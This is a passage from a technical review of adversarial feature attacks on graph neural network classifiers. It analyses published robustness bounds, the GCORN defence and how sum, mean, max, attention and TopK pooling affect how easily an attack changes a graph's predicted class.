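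If the target returns only a label, most queries yield no information, because the label stays the same until the attack succeeds. Early work on this problem perturbed graph structure. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker from predicted labels alone, and used genetic algorithms where the target also returned its confidence. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, argued that existing methods needed too many queries to be practical, and used a statistical model of earlier results to choose each query.

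*Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a privacy attack for finding out whether a particular graph was in the training data, using only the labels the classifier returns. The attacker makes many copies of the graph, each with random changes to its node features, and increases the size of the changes in small steps until the guesses about membership start to get worse. A random search for a misclassification would also need perturbed features, repeated queries and returned labels, although this attack does not aim to cause an error.

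### Graph transformers and injected nodes

Graph transformers replace or supplement message passing with attention, which lets every node draw directly on every other node. They usually add positional encodings to retain the graph's structure. These are numbers computed from $A$ that describe a node's position in the graph. Foth and colleagues found that standard gradient attacks on edges fail on these models because many of the encodings do not change smoothly with $A$. Shortest-path lengths, for example, are whole numbers. They instead attacked smooth substitutes that give the same output as the original network on every real graph.

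On datasets of fake-news graphs, where their attack inserted nodes, changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. Their experiments cover edges and inserted nodes but not changes to existing features. Those changes should be easier to compute because, with $A$ fixed, the positional encodings are constants and the rest of the network is differentiable in $X$, so PGD should work without any substitutes.

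An attacker who inserts nodes must also give them features. *PEANUT* (2026) compares several simple choices on node classification, none of which involves optimising the features. All-zero features work but may be easy to detect when there are many new nodes, so the alternatives include the average of the existing features, rescaled random vectors and features copied from randomly chosen nodes. For a graph classifier, the attacker could run PGD on only the inserted rows of $X$. The usual reason to keep $\epsilon$ small does not apply to these rows, because a new node has no original features to stay close to.

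## How a changed feature spreads through message passing

Before pooling, message passing spreads an attacker's change at one atom to the embeddings of several atoms. Abbahaddou and colleagues derived a limit on how far any single embedding can move, and later work on pooling starts from that limit.

### A limit on one embedding's change

Write $\hat A$ for the matrix of weights in the GCN rule, with $\hat A_{uv}=1/\sqrt{(1+d_u)(1+d_v)}$ if $v$ is $u$ itself or one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The attacker may change every node's features by up to $\epsilon$. Let $\Delta_u^{(\ell)}$ be the length of the resulting change in node $u$'s embedding after layer $\ell$. A layer does three things to this change:

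1. It adds up the changes at $u$ and its neighbours, weighted by $\hat A$. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths.
2. It multiplies by $W^{(\ell)}$. This lengthens a vector by at most the spectral norm $\|W^{(\ell)}\|$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch anything.
3. It applies ReLU, which never moves two numbers further apart.

Together these steps give

$$\Delta_u^{(\ell)}\le\|W^{(\ell)}\|\sum_v\hat A_{uv}\,\Delta_v^{(\ell-1)} .$$

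Applying this inequality to all $L$ layers, and using $\Delta_v^{(0)}\le\epsilon$, gives

$$\Delta_u^{(L)}\le\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|W^{(\ell)}\|\Big)\,\hat w_u\,\epsilon,\qquad \hat w_u=\sum_v(\hat A^L)_{uv}.$$

The factor $\hat w_u$ is the sum of the weights of all $L$-step walks from $u$. Each step follows an edge or stays at the same node, and a walk's weight is the product of the normalised weights $\hat A$ along its steps. For one layer on ethanol, $\hat w_u$ is 0.91, 1.15 and 0.91. These values also set the size of each atom's gradient in the earlier PGD example.

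Abbahaddou and colleagues describe the walks as having length $L-1$, perhaps because they count the nodes between the two ends, but in their proof they multiply $L$ steps. They also leave the node itself out of the sum in their main text but include it in the proof. The numbers below follow the proof.

The product of the weight norms often overestimates how much a change can grow. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, yet each has norm 2, so the product is 4. The limit is exact only if the change reaching each layer lies in the direction that layer stretches most, the nodes' changes all point the same way, and ReLU removes none of the change.

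### A star with three leaves

In a star graph with one centre joined to three leaves, the centre has degree 4 and each leaf has degree 2, counting self-loops. A single GCN layer without learned weights or ReLU therefore weights the centre's own feature by $1/4$, each leaf's own feature by $1/2$, and any feature passed along an edge by $1/\sqrt8\approx0.354$.

A change of 1 at the centre moves the centre's embedding by 0.25 and each of the three leaves' embeddings by 0.354, so the centre influences each leaf more than itself. The total movement is 1.31. A change of 1 at a leaf moves that leaf's embedding by 0.5 and the centre's by 0.354, for a total of 0.85, and does not affect the other two leaves.

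The totals 1.31 and 0.85 are also the values of $\hat w_u$ for the centre and a leaf. Because $\hat A$ is symmetric, $\hat w_u$ measures both how much change a node can receive from all nodes and how much a change at that node passes on to all of them. If all four nodes move by 1 in the same direction, the centre's embedding moves by exactly 1.31. Walks of length $L-1=0$ would give a limit of 1, which is too small, so the correct length is $L=1$.

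As with pooling, the choice of budget changes which node looks exposed. These are the largest possible moves of each embedding:

| Budget | Centre | Leaf |
|---|---|---|
| every node may move by 1 | 1.31 | 0.85 |
| total change of 1, spread freely | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| one node may move by 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The centre is more exposed than the leaf when every node may change, because it collects features from three neighbours, but the leaf is more exposed when only one node may change, because it keeps half of its own features. The published limit covers the first row. It also holds for the other two rows, but is looser than necessary there.

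### What density and depth change

In a GCN, sparsity mostly does not make feature attacks harder. Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that it does, since a dense graph offers more walks along which a change can spread, but the GCN's normalisation gives each walk a smaller weight as the number of walks grows. If every node has the same number of neighbours, the weights in each row of $\hat A$ add up to 1, so $\hat w_u=1$ at any depth. This holds for a ring of 20 nodes, a complete graph of 20 nodes and 20 nodes without any edges. In general, no eigenvalue of $\hat A$ exceeds 1, so the sum of $\hat w_u$ over all nodes is at most $n$, which the edgeless graph already reaches.

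Uneven degrees matter more. In a star with 100 leaves, one layer gives the centre $\hat w_u=7.05$ and each leaf 0.57. The sum over all nodes is 64, well below $n=101$, but the hub's embedding can move seven times as far as any node's features did. (Sparse random graphs tend to have relatively uneven degrees, which lowers the sum, so there may be something to the tendency that Abbahaddou and colleagues describe.)

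Density affects how widely a single change spreads. In a ring, one layer passes a change in one node's features to three nodes, including the node itself, with a weight of $1/3$ each. In a complete graph, it passes the change to all $n$ nodes with a weight of $1/n$ each, so the weights sum to 1 in both cases.

GIN has no normalisation, so the effect of a changed feature depends strongly on the graph's density. Leaving out the learned parts, a change of 1 at the centre of the three-leaf star moves all four embeddings by 1, for a total of 4, while the same change at a leaf gives a total of 2. With $\zeta=0$, the same derivation works for GIN if $A+I$ replaces $\hat A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the largest stretch of each network $T^{(\ell)}$ replaces the weight norm. The factor $\hat w_u$ then counts walks. With $d$ neighbours per node it equals $(1+d)^L$, which after five layers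 is 243 for a ring and 161,051 for a graph with ten neighbours per node. Training can offset some of this growth by making the weights smaller.

The GIN theorem that Abbahaddou and colleagues published looks different. Its limit on the change is

$$\prod_{\ell}\|W^{(\ell)}\|\,(B\,L\,d_{\max}+\epsilon),$$

where $B$ limits the size of the features and $d_{\max}$ is the largest degree. This stays large even when $\epsilon=0$ and nothing has changed, because the proof replaces the neighbours' change with the largest size their features could have. For small budgets, the walk count gives a far better limit.

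In a GCN, adding layers spreads a change without making the walk factor grow. On the three-leaf star, $\hat w_u$ for the centre goes from 1.31 with one layer to 1.23 with two, and approaches 1.25 as the number of layers increases. A change of 1 at a leaf moves that leaf by 0.5 after one layer. After two layers, it moves that leaf by 0.375 and the other two leaves by 0.125 each. The risk from depth comes from the weights, because their effect can compound across layers. If every layer can stretch a vector by 1.5, two layers can stretch it by 2.25 and five by 7.6.

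Structural attacks are worse in this respect because an altered edge acts at every layer, while features enter the computation only at the first, as Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*. Their bound for structural attacks therefore includes the square of the product of the weight norms.

### Expected robustness

Abbahaddou and colleagues use the limit to prove a theorem about random perturbations. They draw a graph from the data and a perturbed version from within the budget, and define the network's expected vulnerability as the probability that the output moves by more than a threshold $\tau$:

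$$\mathrm{Adv}_\epsilon[f]=\Pr\big(\|f(A,X')-f(A,X)\|>\tau\big).$$

A network has expected robustness at level $\gamma$ if this probability is at most $\gamma$. In graph classification, $\tau$ applies to the change in the class probabilities, so a large change counts even if the predicted class stays the same.

For feature attacks on a GCN, their theorem gives

$$\gamma=\frac{\epsilon}{\tau}\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|W^{(\ell)}\|\Big)\max_u\hat w_u$$

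when the output distance is the largest change at any node, and the same expression with $\sum_u\hat w_u$ when it is the total change. The theorem covers the node embeddings themselves. Ennadir and colleagues later extended it through pooling.

The proof uses Markov's inequality to turn the limit on each embedding into a bound on a probability. Under this inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds $\tau$ is at most its average divided by $\tau$. This step loses information for a single graph. If the limit on the change is below $\tau$, no allowed perturbation can change the embedding by more than $\tau$, so the probability is zero and any positive $\gamma$ overstates it. If the limit is $\tau$ or more, $\gamma$ is at least 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

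This makes one of their experiments hard to interpret. They compare $\gamma$ with a sampled estimate of the vulnerability on Cora at $\epsilon=0.1$ and describe the bound as tight. But Cora is a single graph, so if the theorem holds for the distance they measured, the true vulnerability is zero wherever $\gamma$ is below 1.

### Why a small average does not limit the worst case

Abbahaddou and colleagues also state, as a lemma, that a network with expected robustness $\gamma$ has worst-case robustness $\gamma$. They argue that the worst-case attacks are a subset of the allowed perturbations, so the probability of harm over the subset can't exceed the probability over the whole set.

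An attacker chooses perturbations deliberately, so the subset is dangerous if it contains any harmful perturbation. A randomly drawn perturbation is less likely to be both harmful and in the subset than to be harmful at all, but every perturbation in the subset could still be harmful, even if random draws rarely land there.

A counterexample on the earlier PROTEINS graph, whose feature matrix has 117 entries, shows that the lemma is false. In it, the budget caps the total change, and the prediction flips whenever the change goes more than half the budget in one particular direction. A uniformly random perturbation does this about three times in a billion, so the expected vulnerability is practically zero. But an attacker who follows the gradient in that direction succeeds in one step.

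The theorem doesn't depend on it, though, because the proof shows that the limit holds for every allowed perturbation, including the worst one, and only then takes the average. The later proofs by Ennadir and colleagues do the same. So Abbahaddou and colleagues are right that their analysis applies to worst-case attacks, but not for the reason they give. Estimating vulnerability by sampling doesn't provide this guarantee for worst-case attacks.

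In their work on initialization, Ennadir and colleagues instead define a worst-case risk, which is the largest change in the output over all allowed perturbations of a graph, averaged over graphs. They note that limiting the effect of the worst perturbation also limits the effect of all the others. Because the risk is an average, it can be low even if a few graphs are very fragile.

### GCORN: keeping the weights from stretching

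The theorem contains the product of the weight norms, which can be lowered by keeping every norm near 1. Shrinking all the weights would also lower the product, but it would shrink the embeddings too, and a classifier head with larger weights could undo the effect. Abbahaddou and colleagues instead push each weight matrix towards an orthonormal one. A square orthonormal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so the network keeps the scale of its embeddings and does not magnify a change in any direction.

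Their network is called GCORN, for Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network. In every forward pass of training, it replaces $W$ with an approximation of the nearest orthonormal matrix. It first divides $W$ by a factor based on its spectral norm and then repeats the update

$$\hat W_{k+1}=\hat W_k\Big(I+\tfrac12\big(I-\hat W_k^\top\hat W_k\big)\Big),$$

or a version with more terms. Each update turns a stretch factor $s$ of the matrix into $s(3-s^2)/2$. A direction that the matrix shrinks by half, for instance, goes from 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

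If the weights were exactly orthonormal, the product of their norms would be 1 at any depth, and a node's change would be at most $\hat w_u\epsilon$. The average change in the node embeddings would then be at most $\epsilon$. However, the constraint applies only to the GCN layers, and the fully connected network that follows them in these experiments may still magnify a change.

For graph classification, they compared GCORN with an ordinary GCN on PROTEINS, DD and NCI1. Both had two message-passing layers followed by a fully connected network, and the evaluation used 10-fold cross-validation. The random attack added normal noise with $\psi=0.5$, and PGD had a budget of 0.2, for which they name no norm. Each cell gives the average accuracy in percent, first for the GCN and then for GCORN:

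| Attack | PROTEINS | DD | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 / 74.1 | 75.8 / 76.4 | 75.7 / 74.8 |
| Random noise | 66.7 / 71.7 | 70.9 / 75.1 | 67.1 / 71.8 |
| PGD | 56.7 / 65.4 | 61.8 / 68.6 | 54.9 / 62.4 |

Under PGD, the GCN loses 14 to 21 points of accuracy and GCORN loses 8 to 12, while GCORN's clean accuracy is almost as high as the GCN's. The two networks differ by 7 to 9 points under PGD, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 across folds. GCORN seems harder to attack, but it is still clearly vulnerable. The table includes no other defence, so it doesn't show whether orthonormal weights work better than the alternatives on whole graphs.

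PGD also does much more damage than noise here, with a difference of 9 to 12 points for the GCN. This makes it seem even more likely that the one-point gap in the pooling paper by Ennadir and colleagues comes from a weak gradient attack, although the budgets may differ.

When Abbahaddou and colleagues estimated the expected vulnerability by sampling on the same three datasets, GCORN and two baselines came out nearly identical. The difference that was clear under PGD therefore did not appear in the measure that the theory was about. One reason may be the size of the perturbations. For these estimates, they let each node's features move by up to 10, whereas two different one-hot vectors are only 1.41 apart. Noise that large probably drowns out the features in any network.

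Their main experiments are on node classification, where they ran each method ten times on five datasets and included other defences. GCORN had the highest accuracy under both noise and PGD on all five. On Cora, accuracy under PGD was 54.1% for the GCN, 71.1% for GCORN and 68.6% for Parseval regularization, an older method that also encourages orthonormal weights. On OGBN-Arxiv, a much larger citation network, the same three were nearly equal, at 67.5%, 68.1% and 67.6%. Under Nettack, a targeted attack, other defences did slightly better than GCORN on two of the five datasets.

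The extra computation is modest. Training on Cora took 4.8 seconds, compared with 2.8 for the GCN. A version with more terms in the update raised accuracy under noise from 77.1% to 78.6% but took 10.9 seconds. The amount of computation the update needs depends on the size of the weight matrices, not the size of the graph.

### What has followed

The 2024 results are still the main evidence on GCORN for whole graphs. Abbahaddou's doctoral thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025), repeats the definition, theorem and experiments essentially unchanged, including the false lemma and the walks of length $L-1$. The pooling paper, which he co-authored, is more careful and claims only some insight into the worst case.

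The thesis adds RobustCRF, a defence for networks that are already trained. It builds a second graph in which each node is a possible input, such as the original graph or a slightly perturbed copy, and links inputs that are close together. It then adjusts the network's predictions so that linked inputs get similar ones, while staying close to the original outputs. RobustCRF requires no knowledge of the architecture, so in principle it would suit graph classification too, but Abbahaddou tested it on node classification.

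The initialization paper takes the theorem in another direction by asking where the weight norms come from. It replaces each norm $\|W^{(\ell)}\|$ with

$$2^t\,\|W_0^{(\ell)}\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(\ell)}\|,$$

where $W_0^{(\ell)}$ holds the initial weights, $W_*^{(\ell)}$ the weights towards which training converges, and $t$ is the number of training epochs. Smaller initial weights and shorter training then give a smaller bound. After 300 epochs, though, $2^t$ is about $2\times10^{90}$. Ennadir and colleagues mention a sharper version that grows much more slowly when the learning rate is small, but anyone who has the trained network can measure its weight norms directly and get a limit at least as good.

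They also interpret the growth with $t$ as proof of a trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy, but an upper bound can grow while the actual vulnerability stays the same or falls. Their experiments support the practical advice better, because initialization made a difference of up to 50% in robustness. Networks used to compare pooling layers should therefore start from the same distribution of weights and train for equally long. Otherwise, a difference that looks like an effect of pooling could come from the message-passing layers before it.

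## When a shifted graph embedding changes the predicted class

Pooling turns changes in the node embeddings into a shift of the graph embedding. The size of that shift alone is not enough to rank pooling methods, because the attacker wants to change the predicted class, which also depends on the classifier head. If the embeddings are tiny and the head magnifies them a hundredfold, a tiny shift can change the class.

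### The margin condition

Suppose the head is linear, so that class $c$ gets the score $l_c=w_c\cdot h_G+b_c$. The margin $m$ is the lead of the predicted class $y$ over the next highest score. If an attack shifts $h_G$ by $\delta$, the lead of $y$ over class $c$ changes by $(w_y-w_c)\cdot\delta$. The prediction can therefore change to $c$ only if

$$\|w_y-w_c\|\,\|\delta\|\ \ge\ l_y-l_c .$$

For a head with several layers, the head's Lipschitz constant $K$ replaces the weights in the bound. $K$ is the largest factor by which the head can magnify the distance between two inputs. The gap between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2K\|\delta\|$, so the class can change only if $\sqrt2K\|\delta\|\ge m$.

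In the ethanol example used earlier for PGD, the margin is 0.80 and the two classes' weights differ by $(1,-1)$, a vector of length $\sqrt2$, so the graph embedding must shift by at least $0.80/\sqrt2 \approx 0.57$ to change the class. If each atom's features may change by up to $\epsilon$, the sum of the embeddings moves by at most $2.97\epsilon$. The class therefore cannot change for any $\epsilon$ below 0.19, which is consistent with PGD changing it at $\epsilon = 0.2$.

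A shift that meets the condition may still not change the predicted class, because only its component along $w_y-w_c$ affects the margin. Adding 5 to both coordinates of ethanol's embedding shifts it perpendicular to $w_y-w_c$, so the margin stays at exactly 0.80.

Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions*, study networks that transform each element of a set, pool the results and pass the pooled result to a head. These are essentially graph classifiers without edges. Nikolentzos and Skianis bound the change in output using a product of three constants, one each for the layers before pooling, the pooling and the head. Ennadir and colleagues define robustness by the distance between outputs, but their proofs only cover the network up to the graph embedding, so their bounds omit the head's constant.

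### Sum and mean on graphs of one size

If every graph has $n$ nodes, leaving out the head removes exactly the factor that would make sum and mean pooling equal. A network with mean pooling and head weights $W$ computes

$$W\Big(\frac1n\sum_u h_u^{(L)}\Big)+b=\frac{W}{n}\sum_u h_u^{(L)}+b ,$$

which is what a network with sum pooling and head weights $W/n$ computes. The two networks give the same scores on every input, clean or attacked, so the same attacks succeed against both. This also works for a head with hidden layers, since only its first layer has to change.

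In the GCN bounds of Ennadir and colleagues, the limit for sum pooling is $n$ times the limit for mean pooling, which is a factor of 39 for a PROTEINS graph of average size. This factor reflects the scale of the embeddings and gives no information about vulnerability. When a sum-pooling network and a mean-pooling network are equivalent, the head after sum pooling has weights 39 times smaller, so the factor cancels.

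Nikolentzos and Skianis find the same ratio for sets. They measure the distance between two sets of equal size by pairing their elements to minimize the total distance between partners. The Lipschitz constant with respect to that total is 1 for sum pooling and $1/M$ for mean pooling, where $M$ is the number of elements in each set. With respect to the average distance between partners, the constants are $M$ and 1. The head can cancel the ratio under either distance.

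Training may not find an equivalent network, even though one exists. Ennadir and colleagues trained all their networks for 100 epochs, with the same learning rate and the same distribution of initial weights. With mean pooling, the head's inputs are much smaller at the start, and its weights may not grow enough in 100 epochs to compensate.

One of their experiments suggests that heads don't fully compensate. Their own pooling layer, RS-Pool, represents a graph by the dominant direction of its node embeddings, multiplied by a scaling factor. On PROTEINS, they divided this factor by larger and larger constants. The attack success rate fell, while clean accuracy peaked at an intermediate value and then declined. A head could absorb any such constant completely, and if it had, neither figure would have changed. So trained networks with sum and mean pooling may well differ in vulnerability, but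 the factor $n$ doesn't tell us which is more vulnerable.

### Two attacks on five nodes

Max pooling has no such equivalence, and it can be more robust or less robust than the other two, as a small example shows. Suppose a graph has five nodes with one-dimensional embeddings of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The network changes its prediction when the pooled value exceeds 2.0 for sum pooling, 0.4 for mean pooling or 1.2 for max pooling. The sum threshold is five times the mean threshold, and the graph has five nodes, so the sum and mean networks are equivalent on this graph.

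| | Sum (threshold 2.0) | Mean (threshold 0.4) | Max (threshold 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Add 0.2 to every node | 2.4, class changes | 0.48, class changes | 1.1 |
| Add 0.4 to the largest node | 1.8 | 0.36 | 1.3, class changes |

The first attack shifts the mean and the maximum by 0.2 each but changes the class only under mean pooling. The second shifts the sum and the maximum by 0.4 each and changes the class only under max pooling. A shift of 0.2 is therefore enough to change the class under mean pooling, even though a shift of 0.4 is too small under sum pooling.

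Max pooling fails once the cap per node exceeds 0.3, whether the attacker may change every node or only one. Sum and mean pooling fail above 0.12 if the attacker may change every node, and above 0.6 if only one node may change. These numbers depend on the thresholds. With a threshold of 1.0, max pooling would have failed under both attacks in the table.

Nikolentzos and Skianis measured something similar on real data, but they used sets instead of graphs and did not optimise the perturbations. On ModelNet40, a dataset of 3D objects represented as point clouds, they added to each test object the point with the largest norm in the data. Accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points with mean pooling and by 20.1 with max pooling. On Polarity, a dataset of movie review snippets represented as sets of word vectors, they added a random number between 0 and 0.2 to every entry of every vector. Accuracy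 fell by 13.6 points with mean pooling and by 4.8 with max pooling, with standard deviations of 7.1 and 3.7.

The perturbation type and the dataset changed together, so the reversal could be partly due to the dataset. The noise was also always positive, with an average of 0.1, so averaging over many words did not cancel it. Noise centred on zero would probably have done less damage to mean pooling.

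The Polarity result also seems to be a case where shift and damage disagree. If a network pooled the word vectors directly, this noise would move each coordinate of the mean by about 0.1, and each coordinate of the maximum by at least that much on average. Max pooling nevertheless lost less accuracy. (The comparison is only suggestive, since a learned layer transforms the word vectors before pooling and can change both shifts.)

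### When graph sizes vary

Real datasets contain graphs of different sizes, and the same head classifies all of them. No single rescaling makes sum and mean pooling equivalent, because each graph would need its own factor $n$.

Keep the thresholds of 2.0 and 0.4, and consider graphs of various sizes whose node embeddings all average 0.28. The attacker may move every node by the same amount, up or down. This table gives the smallest move that reaches the threshold:

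| Nodes | Sum before the attack | Move needed, sum pooling | Move needed, mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 1.96 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 5.60 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

A threshold of 2.0 on the sum is equivalent to a threshold of $2.0/n$ on the average, which falls as the graph grows. At seven nodes, the clean graph lies almost exactly on this threshold. At ten and twenty nodes, the sum exceeds the threshold even before the attack, so the network assigns the other class and the attacker has to lower the embeddings to change it.

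In this example, sum pooling is easier to attack than mean pooling for graphs with 6 to 12 nodes, and harder to attack for smaller and larger graphs. Sum pooling's vulnerability depends on how close a graph's size puts it to the decision boundary, so it doesn't increase steadily with graph size, as one would expect from the factor $n$.

A feature attack doesn't change the number of nodes, so on any one graph the shift under sum pooling is still $n$ times the shift under mean pooling. If the attacker can also insert nodes, a fixed factor no longer relates the two shifts. Nikolentzos and Skianis consider three distances between sets of different sizes and find that sum, mean and max pooling each have a finite Lipschitz constant under only one, which is different for each pooling function. For example, adding an element close to zero hardly changes a sum but can halve the mean of a set that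 had only one element.

### What the published bounds can support

The GCN bounds of Ennadir and colleagues limit how far one network's graph embedding can move. Combined with the head's constant and a particular graph's margin, such a bound can prove that the graph's predicted class won't change, as it did for ethanol up to 0.19. Ranking pooling methods by their bounds is riskier, because the bounds leave out the head and some are looser than others.

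Nikolentzos and Skianis checked how tight the bounds are for sets by comparing 4,950 pairs of point clouds. For pooling alone, the bounds for mean and sum were tight and the bound for max was relatively loose. In networks with a learned layer before and after pooling, only the bound for mean stayed tight, while the bound for sum was relatively loose and the bound for max was very loose. A high bound for max pooling may therefore reflect a weak proof more than a fragile network. Each pair contained two different objects rather than clean and attacked versions of one object, so the bounds may be more or less tight for small perturbations.

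As noted earlier, the GIN limit that Abbahaddou and colleagues derived for a single node's embedding stays large even with a budget of zero, and the GIN bounds for pooling inherit this fault. In the version that the proof supports, the limit for mean pooling is

$$\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|W^{(\ell)}\|\Big)\Big(\frac{2BL|E|}{n}+\epsilon\Big),$$

where $B$ limits the length of the feature vectors and $|E|$ is the number of edges. The limit for sum pooling is $n$ times this. The limit for max pooling has the largest degree in place of the average degree $2|E|/n$.

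For two GIN layers on a graph where every node has four neighbours, with $B=1$ and all weight norms equal to 1, the formula gives a limit of $8+\epsilon$. Raising the budget $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.01 therefore raises the limit only from 8 to 8.01.

The proof assumes that no embedding in any layer is longer than $B$. This assumption alone gives a limit four times tighter than the proof's, because two such embeddings, or two averages of them, can be at most $2B=2$ apart. The earlier walk count gives a limit of $25\epsilon$, or 0.25 for a budget of 0.01.

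The theorem and its proof also differ on which pooling method gets an extra factor. The theorem multiplies the limit for mean pooling by $\sqrt{n,d_L}$, presumably a misprint for $\sqrt{\min\{n,d_L\}}$, where $d_L$ is the length of a node embedding. The proof applies the factor to max pooling instead. This makes more sense, because max pooling can take each coordinate from a different node and so combine changes at several nodes, while the mean never moves further than the node embedding that moved most.

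The swap between the theorem and its proof is large enough to reverse the ranking of mean and max pooling. The networks in the experiments have node embeddings of length 32, so the factor is 5.7 for graphs with at least 32 nodes. On the graph with four neighbours per node and no attack, the theorem gives about 45 for mean pooling and 8 for max pooling, while the proof gives 8 for mean and 45 for max. Any comparison of the two that cites the GIN theorem therefore depends on which version is meant, and neither version is informative for small budgets.

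### Measured shift and attack success

Ennadir and colleagues also measured the shift directly, as the distance between the graph embeddings of clean and attacked graphs in PROTEINS and DD, and plotted it beside the attack success rate. Sum pooling had the largest shift, followed in order by max, mean and RS-Pool. They interpret this order as consistent with their GCN theorem, and they connect RS-Pool's small shift with its lower attack success rate. They don't say which attack they used for these measurements.

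The paper gives numerical attack success rates only for RS-Pool on PROTEINS with a budget of 0.2. They range from 19.9% to 21.3%, depending on how many steps the layer uses to approximate the dominant direction. The paper doesn't define the denominator. From a clean accuracy of 74%, losing 21% of the correctly classified graphs would reduce accuracy to about 58%, while losing 21% of all graphs would reduce it to about 53%.

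For sum, mean and max pooling, the loss in accuracy is a reasonable substitute, and it doesn't follow the order of the shifts. The paper reports three structural attacks on each of the two datasets. The losses came in the same order as the shifts in only one of these six tests, the gradient attack on DD. On PROTEINS, the same attack lowered accuracy by 28 points with sum pooling, 37 with mean pooling and 45 with max pooling, even though sum pooling had the largest shift. In the other four tests, max pooling lost between 30 and 54 points, while sum and mean pooling each lost at most 15.

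None of the four feature-attack tests on these datasets reproduces the order either, though some of the differences are well within the noise. Mean pooling lost the least in five of the six structural tests, as its small shift would suggest, but overall shift is a poor predictor of attack success across pooling methods. It should be a better predictor within a single trained network, where the head stays the same and each graph keeps its clean margin.

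Their tightness check does not fill this gap. On PROTEINS and ENZYMES, they compared the GCN bound with the measured shift at several budgets and found a "clear correlation" for every pooling method. But the bound is proportional to $\epsilon$, and the shift also tends to grow with $\epsilon$, so the two would correlate even if the bound were a hundred times too large. Judging tightness requires the ratio of the bound to the shift. Even a tight bound on the shift would not account for the head and the margin.

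It would be better to compare pooling methods by the share of the margin that an attack removes. For each graph, this share is the drop in the correct class's lead divided by its lead before the attack, and the prediction changes when the share exceeds 1. For ethanol with every atom moved by 0.2, the share is 1.05 with either sum pooling or the equivalent mean pooling. Ennadir and colleagues report no margins, so we cannot calculate this share from their shifts.

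## Pooling that weights, selects, sorts or merges nodes

Sum, mean and max pooling apply a fixed rule to every graph. Many newer pooling layers learn which nodes matter from the node embeddings, which depend on the features. As with fixed pooling, a feature attack can change what a node contributes to the graph embedding. It can also change the node's weight, whether the layer keeps it, its position in the sorted order, or which nodes it merges with.

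### Attention weights

Attention pooling computes a weighted average of the node embeddings:

$$s_u=q\cdot g(Wh_u),\qquad \alpha_u=\frac{e^{s_u}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}},\qquad h_G=\sum_u\alpha_u h_u .$$

Here $W$ and $q$ are learned, $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, $s_u$ is the node's score and $\alpha_u$ its weight. The weights add up to 1, so a node can gain weight only if others lose it. *Gated Graph Sequence Neural Networks* (2015) uses an earlier, related method that gives each node its own gate, computed from its embedding and original features. One node's weight can then rise without lowering the others, but a changed feature reaches the gate directly, without going through message passing first.

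If an attack changes the embeddings by small amounts $\Delta h_u$ and the scores by $\Delta s_u$, the graph embedding shifts by about

$$\sum_u\alpha_u\,\Delta h_u+\sum_u\alpha_u\,(h_u-h_G)\,\Delta s_u .$$

The first sum is how much the weighted average would shift if the weights stayed fixed. The second comes from the change in the weights and is largest for nodes whose embeddings lie far from the average.

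Suppose two nodes have embeddings $(0,10)$ and $(0,-10)$, and attention pooling uses the first coordinate as the score. Both nodes have weight 0.5, so $h_G=(0,0)$. Raising the first node's score by 0.1 raises its weight to 0.525 and moves the second coordinate of $h_G$ to 0.5. Under mean pooling, the same change would move $h_G$ by only 0.05. With embeddings of $(0,100)$ and $(0,-100)$, the shift under attention would be 5.0, and it keeps growing with the distance between the embeddings.

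Nikolentzos and Skianis prove that some attention poolings, unlike sum, mean and max pooling, have no finite Lipschitz constant under any of the three distances between sets that they study, even when all sets have the same size. They also report that using a modified form of attention, which has a finite constant in the setting it was designed for, doesn't solve this problem.

This result is less serious for a trained network, because it relies on embeddings that can lie arbitrarily far apart, and real features have a limited range. If no two embeddings can be further than $D$ apart, and a score changes at most $K_s$ times as fast as its embedding, then $h_G$ moves at most $1+K_sD$ times as far as the node that moves most. For mean pooling the factor is 1. Attention can therefore be much more sensitive than mean pooling, but how much depends on $K_s$ and $D$, which can be measured in the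 trained network.

An attacker who may change one node by a large amount can also raise that node's attention score until it dominates the weighted average. In a PROTEINS graph with 39 nodes and equal scores, each node has a weight of 2.6%. Raising one score by 3.6 gives that node half of the total weight, whereas under mean pooling it would stay at 2.6%. Limiting scores to between −1 and 1 prevents any node in this graph from exceeding about 16%. Attention can also work against the attacker, since changing the content of a node with almost no weight has little effect unless its score rises too.

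### Keeping only the highest-scoring nodes

TopK pooling keeps some nodes and drops the rest. Gao and Ji (2019), in *Graph U-Nets*, introduced a version under the name gPool. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a score for each node, $y_u=h_u\cdot p/\|p\|$, where $p$ is a learned vector.
2. Keep the $k$ nodes with the highest scores.
3. Multiply each kept embedding by a gate, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(y_u)$, which lies between 0 and 1.
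4. Keep the edges between the surviving nodes and delete all others.

The result is a smaller graph, on which the network can run more message passing and pool again.

We can see the effect of a near tie with ethanol's GCN embeddings from earlier, again pretending that the features can take any value. Let $k=2$ and $p=(1,1.02)$, and let $h_G$ be the sum of the gated embeddings of the two kept atoms. The attacker raises the end carbon's first feature from 1 to 1.021.

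| | End carbon | Middle carbon | Oxygen | $h_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.6358 | 0.8107 | 0.6428 | (0.78, 0.61) |
| Score after | 0.6432 | 0.8167 | 0.6428 | (1.12, 0.28) |

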